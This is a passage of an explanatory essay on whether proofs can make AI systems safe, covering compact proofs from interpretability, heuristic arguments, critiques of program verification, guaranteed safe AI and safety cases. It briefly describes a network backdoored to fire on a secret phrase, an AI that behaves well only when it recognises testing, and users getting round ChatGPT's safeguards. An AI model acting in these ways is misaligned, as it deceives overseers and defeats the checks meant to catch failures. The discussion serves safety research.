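Branch and bound uses no knowledge of what a network's parts do. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to learn this by working backwards from the weights to an algorithm people can understand. If the algorithm describes the network correctly, it should make proofs about the network shorter, just as an invariant can replace a list of configurations.

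Jason Gross and colleagues tested this idea in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). They trained 151 small transformers to read a few numbers and output the largest. With four numbers that can each take 64 values, there are 16.8 million possible lists, and running a network on all of them gives its exact accuracy. A shorter proof can use the fact that the network attends mainly to the largest number and copies it to the output. It only has to check this for pairs or triples of numbers, which are far fewer than the full lists, and combine the results.

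*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes each proof as a program that takes the network's weights and an explanation of how they work, and returns an accuracy that the network is certain to reach. A wrong explanation can make the guarantee weak but not false, so the strength of the guarantee also measures how good the explanation is. Gross and colleagues compared 102 proof strategies and found that more faithful explanations gave better guarantees.

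In a 2024 follow-up, Wilson Wu and colleagues examined networks that had learned to combine rearrangements of five objects. Their proofs ran about three times faster than checking every case, and for 45% of the networks the proofs guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95%. Explanations from earlier research had seemed convincing but gave no useful guarantee.

These are toy problems, and a threefold reduction is small compared with the reduction a large language model would require. The transformers in the first study had a single layer and lacked some standard components. Gross and colleagues also couldn't shorten the part of the proof about copying by much.

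"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" identifies "structureless errors" as the main obstacle. An explanation of a network never matches its weights exactly, and the remainder has no pattern that can be described briefly. A short proof therefore has to assume the worst about each leftover piece. Suppose each of 100 pieces might shift the output by 0.01 in either direction. In the worst case, they shift it by 1 in total. If their directions are unrelated, they mostly cancel out and a typical shift is about 0.1, but the proof can't assume that they are unrelated.

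### Heuristic arguments

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit organisation in California, wants to make such assumptions legitimate. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) proposes looking for a "heuristic estimator", an algorithm that would take an exactly defined quantity and some arguments about it, and return a best guess at its value. The quantity might be a network's average output, or the probability that it does something forbidden on an input drawn at random from a specified distribution.

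Their main principle is the presumption of independence, which treats two quantities as unrelated unless an argument shows otherwise. In the network with two hidden units, suppose we choose x1 and x2 at random. Each hidden unit is positive half the time, so the first estimate of how often both are positive is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. If someone then points out that x1 − x2 and x2 − x1 always have opposite signs, the estimate drops to 0.

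A new argument can raise or lower an estimate, while a valid proof remains valid whatever else people discover. Christiano and colleagues accept this loss of certainty because estimates may be feasible where proofs are not.

The approach also differs from testing. Suppose a chatbot has two filters, and each misses one harmful output in 10,000. A million tests on harmful outputs would probably never show both failing together. The presumption of independence gives an estimate of one in 100 million. If both filters turn out to have learned from the same faulty data, the estimate has to rise, perhaps to nearly one in 10,000.

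Mathematicians have long argued this way. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) mentions a heuristic argument that Paul Erdős and Stanisław Ulam gave for Fermat's Last Theorem in 1971, before anyone had proved it. The theorem says that for any exponent n above 2, two nth powers of positive whole numbers never add up to another nth power. High powers are so rare that if they were scattered at random, two of them would almost never add up to a third. The same reasoning predicts infinitely many solutions for cubes, but there are none. Little earlier work tried to state exact rules for such arguments.

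So far ARC has made more progress in stating the problem than in solving it. The 2022 paper sets out conditions a good estimator should meet and describes a simple but inadequate candidate. Its main open question is whether any estimator can accept the arguments that seem valid without also accepting spurious ones. In 2024 Christiano and other ARC researchers added that an estimator shouldn't be able to predict its own errors, a condition much like one that logical inductors meet. They ran into obstacles when they tried to make this idea precise.

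Also in 2024, Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton of ARC estimated how often small language models produce very rare outputs. They compared methods that extrapolate from the models' internal values, which are closer to heuristic arguments, with methods that search for inputs that cause the rare output. Both kinds did better than random sampling, but the search methods were more accurate.

One objection is that people can choose their arguments selectively. A company that wants a low estimate of risk, for example, could submit only the arguments that lower it. Formal proofs don't have this problem, because omitting a fact can't make a false conclusion provable from true axioms. An estimator would need some way to resist selective arguments, or someone with an interest in finding the missing ones.

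The estimate also depends on the distribution of inputs, so, like random testing, it offers little protection against an attacker looking for a rare failure. The forbidden behaviour still needs an exact definition, so heuristic arguments don't help specify honesty.

The presumption of independence is least reliable when someone has designed a network to deceive. The person who trained it could make several seemingly unrelated units activate together on one secret phrase. Unless someone notices the connection, the estimate will be far too low. A proof whose input region includes the phrase has to account for it, even if nobody suspects the phrase exists.

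## What does a proof leave open about a system acting in the world?

The proof that the boiler program outputs "open" for every reading above 800 would be valid even if nobody had built the boiler. Once the boiler is built, the people nearby depend on a chip, a sensor and a valve that the proof doesn't cover. Similarly, a theorem about a neural network that computes with real numbers can be false for the version a computer runs, which rounds those numbers. A similar gap exists between every program and the machine it controls. Computer scientists and philosophers argued about this gap in the 1970s and 1980s, and many of their arguments have returned in the debate about AI.

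### Does a proof need readers?

In 1979 the computer scientists Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis attacked program verification in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*. They began by describing how mathematicians come to believe a theorem. Its author explains the proof to colleagues, referees read it, and other mathematicians simplify it and use the result in their own work. This process tends to expose mistakes. A proof that interests nobody gets none of this scrutiny, so it deserves less confidence.

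"Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs" argues that proofs about programs will never attract the interest that mathematical proofs do. In its example, a programmer gives a verifier a 300-line program and returns hours later to find a 20,000-line proof and the message "VERIFIED". Nobody would read that proof for pleasure or explain it to a friend. Real programs also have long, untidy specifications, and even a small change to a program may require a new proof.

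Omohundro thinks the paper by De Millo, Lipton and Perlis set computer science back by decades. Its point about readers is certainly weaker now, because a proof checker checks every line, however tedious. But people still have to examine the checker and the statement it checks, and the social process matters as much there as the paper supposed. In 2026, people outside Lean's development team exposed two bugs in its kernel by finding ways to exploit them. A committee of physicists also had to compare OpenAI's formal statement with the real Yang-Mills problem.

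### Abstract machines and physical ones

In 1988, the philosopher James Fetzer made an objection that would apply even if every proof were short and widely read. In *Program Verification: The Very Idea*, he distinguished an abstract machine, which consists only of definitions, from a physical one, which is a causal system. We can prove what the instruction "add 3 to r" does on an abstract machine because the machine's definition settles it. What happens when a processor executes the instruction depends on voltages, temperature and the condition of the chip. Experience can make claims about these more or less probable, but it can't prove them. Fetzer concluded that verification as a completely reliable guarantee of a program's performance is "not even a theoretical possibility".

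Ten computer scientists replied to Fetzer's article in a letter that called it "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous". They complained that he was attacking a position nobody held, since everyone in the field knew that a proof about a program doesn't cover the hardware.

In the 1980s, researchers at Britain's Ministry of Defence designed a microprocessor called Viper for uses where a failure could kill people. Its promoters advertised a mathematical proof that the design was correct. Charter Technologies, which had bought rights to the chip, sued the ministry over these claims in 1991 but went into liquidation before the trial, so no court ruled on what "proof" meant. Avra Cohn, who had done much of the formal work on Viper, had already warned that logical reasoning can't apply to a physical device or to a designer's intention.

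Jon Barwise, who gave Hilbert's thesis its name, joined the dispute in 1989. He used the term "fallacy of identification" for confusing a thing with a mathematical model of it, and he thought Fetzer's point applied to all applied mathematics. An engineer's calculation that a bridge can carry a certain load is also about equations, and the actual bridge may have a cracked beam, but nobody concludes that the calculation is worthless. Fetzer is right that no deployment claim is purely mathematical, but his argument gives no reason to doubt a proof of a behaviour claim, or to do without one.

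### The rising moon

On 5 October 1960, an American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland reported a large Soviet missile attack after its radar detected the rising moon. The philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith used this example in *The Limits of Correctness* (1985) because the false alarm didn't require a programming error or a faulty part. The designers' model of what the radar might detect didn't include the moon.

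Smith pointed out that a "correct" program is one that meets its specification, and that people write specifications in terms of a model. Logicians have a well-developed theory of how sentences relate to models, but there is no comparable theory of how models relate to the world. Models are useful because they leave out almost everything, but a computer that launches a missile or opens a valve acts on the world itself, including the parts its designers left out. Better chips would help with the problem Fetzer described, but not with the differences between a model and the world.

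### Where verified software has gone wrong

These arguments don't show how often the gaps cause trouble. Experience with verified software gives some idea.

The best-known example is seL4, an operating-system kernel, the program that controls what all the other programs on a computer may do. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and his colleagues completed a proof that its 8,700 lines of C code do what the specification requires. The proof runs to about 200,000 lines of Isabelle. Earlier testing and use had revealed 16 defects in the C code, and work on the proof revealed another 144. The proof assumed that the compiler, about 600 lines of assembly code, the code that starts the kernel, and the hardware all worked correctly. Later work removed the assumption about the compiler for some processors.

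A proof still depends on assumptions about the hardware, and one common assumption is false of many real memory chips. One axiom for a Turing machine is that squares away from the head keep their symbols, and proofs about programs assume something similar about memory. In 2014, Yoongu Kim and colleagues showed that repeatedly reading one row of a memory chip can change bits in neighbouring rows. They produced these errors in 110 of the 129 modules they tested. The following year, researchers at Google used this effect, known as Rowhammer, to let an ordinary program take control of a computer. A kernel with a flawless proof could still be vulnerable on such a computer.

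CompCert, a C compiler by Xavier Leroy, comes with a proof that the machine code it produces behaves as the C program should. In 2011 Xuejun Yang and colleagues at the University of Utah reported on three years of testing C compilers with randomly generated programs, which had exposed more than 325 previously unknown bugs. In CompCert they found wrong code caused by the front end, which the proof didn't cover. CompCert also sometimes produced an instruction containing a number too large for the processor, because the formal description of the processor had left out the limit. They found no bugs in the verified middle part of CompCert, though they found some in the corresponding part of every other compiler they tested. They also tested a newer version of CompCert for about six years of processor time and found no wrong code.

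In 2017, Pedro Fonseca and colleagues at the University of Washington reported 16 bugs from a study of three verified distributed systems, in which several computers cooperate by exchanging messages. Eleven were in the unverified code that connected the verified part to the network, the disk and the rest of the computer. Three were in the specifications and two were in the verification tools. Some bugs made servers crash or return wrong results to users. The researchers found no mistakes in the communication protocols, which the proofs covered, although such mistakes are common in unverified systems.

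In CompCert and the distributed systems, the proofs seem to have worked where they applied, and most bugs were in code or descriptions that were assumed to be correct. The three distributed systems were research prototypes, so the exact proportions may not hold for other software. The pattern is still a concern for anyone facing an adversary, who can attack the unverified code just as well as the verified code.

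### Guaranteed safe AI

Skalse, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose designing AI systems so that the assumptions behind a safety proof are explicit. Their proposal, which Tegmark and Omohundro helped to write, has three components:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, including what is uncertain.
- A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
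- A verifier produces a certificate that the AI meets the specification, provided that the world model is right.

They want this because they consider testing inadequate for powerful systems. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for several months, for example, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. A more capable system might recognise when it is being tested and behave well only then.

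Skalse and colleagues do accept that tests can support numerical claims. If an autonomous car drives a million miles without a test driver having to intervene, they write, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because a car that fails once every million miles on average would still pass the test about 37% of the time. The conclusion also assumes that driving conditions stay the same. Skalse and colleagues note that human drivers who get used to autonomous cars may become more aggressive around them.

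Each of the three components can be weaker or stronger. A world model could be a learned simulator that nobody can inspect, a model that experts have audited, or, most ambitiously, one proved to be a sound approximation of the laws of physics. A specification could forbid a few specific outcomes or try to capture everything people want. Verification ranges from no quantitative guarantee to a formal proof, with procedures in between whose estimates of the probability of harm approach the true value at a known rate. The word "guaranteed" therefore overstates what some versions of the proposal offer, and even the strong versions may only limit the probability of harm.

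David Dalrymple, the proposal's first author, also launched Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Its founding document, from January 2024, sets the goal of an upper limit on the probability of failure, which need not be zero. When critics called the approach vaporware in early 2025, one defender conceded that it had no compelling demonstrations yet but pointed out that ARIA and others had only recently begun funding the projects that would test it.

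### A guarantee for the boiler

The boiler is simple enough to show a complete guarantee of this kind. Suppose it bursts at a pressure of 900, in the same units as the sensor's readings. The specification is that the pressure stays below 900, and the world model consists of five assumptions:

1. The computer executes the program faithfully and takes a reading every second.
2. Every reading is within 5 units of the true pressure.
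3. The valve is fully open within a second of the command "open", and stays open as long as the program keeps repeating the command.
4. The pressure never rises by more than 20 units in a second.
5. While the valve is fully open, the pressure doesn't rise.

Suppose the pressure starts below 805 and later rises above it. The computer takes its next reading within a second, when the pressure is at most 825. If the pressure is still above 805, the reading is above 800, so the program outputs "open". The valve is fully open within another second, when the pressure is at most 845. Until the pressure falls back to 805, every reading is above 800, so the program keeps the valve open and the pressure doesn't rise. The pressure therefore never exceeds 845.

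The proof takes one paragraph, and nearly all the remaining work is checking whether the assumptions are true. An engineer can compare the sensor with a trusted gauge at several pressures. The burner's maximum power limits how fast the pressure can rise. An inspector can test the fifth assumption by closing all the other outlets, running the burner at full power and seeing whether the open valve keeps the pressure down. If the valve opens on time in 3,000 trials, it probably fails less than once in 1,000 openings, since a valve that failed once in 1,000 openings would pass all the trials only about 5% of the time. However, trials of a new valve don't show how it will work after ten years of rust.

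The proof makes this evidence easy to combine, because the pressure can exceed 845 only if at least one assumption is false. If each assumption has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing in a given year, the chance that any of them fails is at most 5 in 10,000, even if the failures have a common cause. These figures, like those from random tests of a program, would no longer apply if someone were trying to burst the boiler.

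The program can also test some of the assumptions while it runs. Assumptions 2 and 4 imply that no reading is more than 30 units higher than the one before, because the pressure can rise by up to 20 and each reading can be off by up to 5. If a reading is 31 units higher, the model is wrong, and a backup system can turn off the burner. A sensor stuck at 700 would pass this test, but comparing it with a second sensor would reveal the fault.

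The boiler's guarantee depends on a model, so it is useful to monitor for signs that the model has failed. One critic of guaranteed safe AI wrote that monitoring would be pointless if people really had a guarantee, but that is true only of an unconditional guarantee.

Nora Ammann, who also co-wrote the proposal, describes a design that relies less on long-term predictions. An advanced AI runs the system as long as a simple backup controller could still return it to safety. Before each step, the verifier checks that the backup could still do this afterwards. If it couldn't, the backup takes over. The verifier therefore needs to predict only a step or two ahead, but someone still has to establish that the backup works.

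### Can anyone write the world model?

A boiler has only a few important quantities, and its physics is well understood. But Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that the most serious threats from AI involve biology, human minds and societies, and that nobody has a complete set of rules for any of these.

NASA's engineers used formal verification on the rover Perseverance, which landed on Mars in 2021, to show that bugs in the onboard software would not make it fail. They had no proof that the rover would land. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for about 20% of the risk, so even perfect software would leave the other 80%.

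Dickson's main example is DNA synthesis. Tegmark and Omohundro want the machines that make DNA to reject any job that doesn't come with a proof of safety. Dickson thinks that predicting exactly how a new virus would affect people would require simulating a human body for years. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells. The simulation would also have to start from detailed measurements of the body. When scientists mapped about a millionth of a human brain, the data filled 1.4 petabytes, so a whole brain at that level of detail would need more than a billion terabytes.

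Ammann replies that a world model can be sound without being exact. It can specify that a temperature stays below 50 degrees, for instance, without giving the exact temperature. The boiler's assumptions likewise limit how fast the pressure rises but don't predict it. For viruses, she suggests checking whether any protein in the virus could get it into a human cell by interacting with any protein on the cell's surface. This would require modelling only a tiny patch of the cell's membrane. If no combination lets the virus in, it can't infect anyone. The test would also reject some useful gene therapies.

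This would be far easier than simulating a body, though Ammann acknowledges that her full plan is beyond current technology. It would also prove something narrower than safety. A DNA sequence might harm people if it gives a bacterium the gene for a toxin or, as Dickson mentions, if someone inserts it directly into human cells.

Omohundro replies that a biosafety board would draw up a list of permitted sequences, and the synthesis machine would refuse to make anything else. He says that he and Tegmark never intended a machine to work out which sequences are harmless. The board's list can be a precise specification, and proving that a program obeys it is a realistic task. But researchers could no longer make a new sequence without waiting for approval, and biologists would still have to determine whether the listed sequences are safe. Dickson's reading was also understandable, because Tegmark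 and Omohundro wrote that AI systems for biochemical design would not synthesise anything unless it was "provably safe for humans".

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used tool for testing Python programs, argues more generally in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that guaranteed safe AI moves the problem of safety into the world model without solving it, because someone then has to show that the model matches the world. He would rather people ask directly what could go wrong and why they do or don't expect it to happen.

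Ammann responds that every approach to AI safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that people using this one at least write them down where others can examine them. Replacing one problem with another is also worthwhile if the new one is easier. It is easier to determine whether a valve opens within a second than whether a boiler will burst, and the proof shows how answering the first question helps answer the second. Nobody has found a comparable set of smaller questions for determining whether a chatbot will manipulate its users.

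Ammann agrees that her approach is unsuited to chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended for anyone to specify what is safe. She considers it promising for electrical grids, supply chains and critical software. This narrower scope makes the proposal more credible, but critics say it doesn't match the proposal's aims. One complained that advocates cite the dangers of general AI to argue that guarantees are needed, but turn to narrow, well-understood systems to argue that they are feasible. Ammann answers that many narrow applications could together cover a lot, and that securing infrastructure would reduce the damage a dangerous AI could do. That is plausible for attacks that exploit software, but securing infrastructure would not stop an AI from deceiving its users.

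### Provable contracts

Tegmark and Omohundro want to build the proof checker into physical devices. Their "provable contract" is secure hardware that allows an action only after checking that the action meets a formal specification. A drone might take off only with a proof that its flight plan avoids buildings, and a processor might run only programs that carry proofs of compliance. Their "meta-contracts" would govern changes to the rules, for example by requiring a vote.

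They describe how a series of such devices could stop terrorists from using AI to create and release a virus. The design software, the synthesis machine and the drones would each require a proof, so the attack would have to get past all of them. Other contracts could make a program stop working after a certain date or outside a certain area. Processors could also require a steady supply of cryptographic tokens, which a regulator could withhold to shut them down.

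According to Tegmark and Omohundro, a system under such a contract complies because it is "provably physically impossible" for it to do otherwise. This is Barwise's fallacy of identification. A proof can show that violations are impossible in a model of the hardware, but the physical device might differ from the model, as the memory chips affected by Rowhammer did.

Their list of open problems is more careful. It includes finding sensors whose readings people can trust and formal models of tampering. They mention an attack in which someone secretly adds a capacitor to a chip during manufacture. Each time a rarely used instruction runs, it adds a little charge to the capacitor, and enough charge opens a backdoor. The official circuit diagram doesn't include the capacitor, so a proof about the diagram can't reveal it.

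One defence is to have the device erase its cryptographic keys when it detects an intrusion. But an attacker can then disable the device by triggering the erasure, as Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledge. They also want proof that the device would detect every physically possible attack, but this would require a complete list of those attacks, which nobody has.

Dickson also asks how a buyer could know that a machine matches the one described in the proof. The buyer might have to take it apart and compare every circuit with the design. He thinks the user of a chatbot on a company's servers has no way to check. Cryptographic proofs partly solve the chatbot problem, since they can show that an output came from a model whose weights the company has committed to, but they don't show what else the company's computers are doing. Dickson concludes that any guarantee about a physical system would need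 intensive and continuous inspections.

### Assumptions as axioms

Omohundro would add physical assumptions that nobody can prove to the axioms, as cryptographers do with their own unproved assumptions. One candidate is "molecular chaos", roughly the assumption that the speeds of two gas particles are unrelated before they collide. Physicists use it to derive how gases behave, and it has a lot of experimental support but no general proof.

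He admits this is risky when there is an adversary, because a powerful AI might control matter precisely enough to make such an assumption false. He would like to attach a probability to each axiom but isn't sure anyone has a theory of how to do it.

Listing assumptions as axioms makes clear what a proof depends on, but it provides no evidence that the assumptions are true. The evidence for the standard cryptographic assumptions is that many skilled people have tried for decades to break them and failed. This is the kind of social process that De Millo, Lipton and Perlis thought proofs about programs would never have. It works because thousands of systems share a few assumptions. An assumption about one factory's valves or one company's chips will get much less attention.

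Omohundro also appeals to the success of engineering. The world's roughly five million bridges rarely collapse, because engineers follow well-tested design rules. He suggests writing these rules in Lean, so that anyone could check a proof that a new design follows them. History supports his confidence in such rules. Skalse and colleagues report that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that better theory later reduced the rate to less than 0.4% per decade.

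However, these figures are for bridges whose designers wanted them to stand. Another participant in the discussion objected that someone who wanted a bridge to collapse could follow every rule and still build in a fault, by looking for cases the rules don't cover. Omohundro accepts that current engineering practice wouldn't withstand a powerful adversary. He wants proofs that cover every attack available to a specified class of adversaries, but whoever writes that specification has to think of what the adversaries might do.

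Accidents can also expose the limits of a model. In 2024 a container ship lost power and hit the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore, which collapsed, killing six people. Omohundro suggests that better designs for the ship and the bridge could have prevented this. Another commenter replied that a proof can cover a ship's design, but that managers also cut corners and crews ignore manuals, which no proof about the design can rule out.

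### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular place. Companies in the nuclear and defence industries have long prepared them for regulators. The boiler's safety case might include the proof, the valve trials, the inspection schedule and an explanation of why five assumptions are enough.

Formal proof is one of several kinds of evidence in a safety case. Skalse and colleagues call for safety cases with quantitative guarantees, which could rest on tests, theory or both. Developers would have to show that their AI system is safe, as aircraft makers already must, instead of others having to show that it is dangerous. AI companies have also taken up the idea, including OpenAI, which made its own proposal in September 2026.

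*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on the foundations of safety cases for advanced AI, cites both the guaranteed safe AI proposal and a template for arguing that a model isn't capable enough to do serious damage in cyberattacks. The template's evidence comes from testing the model on tasks that a real attack would involve, and it requires no proof about the model's program. The argument stops working once a model can do those tasks. The developers then have to rely on safeguards, and proofs about the software that enforces them could become useful.

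A safety case has to combine evidence about separate parts, as in the boiler example. Skalse and colleagues multiply the failure rates of two backup components if their failures are independent. As with the chatbot's two filters, the combined rate can be far too low if the failures have a common cause, such as hard water that makes two relief valves stick. A proof that either valve alone can keep the pressure down is still correct, but it doesn't show how often both will stick.

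A machine can check the proof in a safety case, but people have to judge the rest, and they may want a particular answer. In 2006 a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a recent safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, found that it was full of errors and had missed the dangers that led to the fire. Many of those responsible had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown successfully for 30 years, and treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm this.
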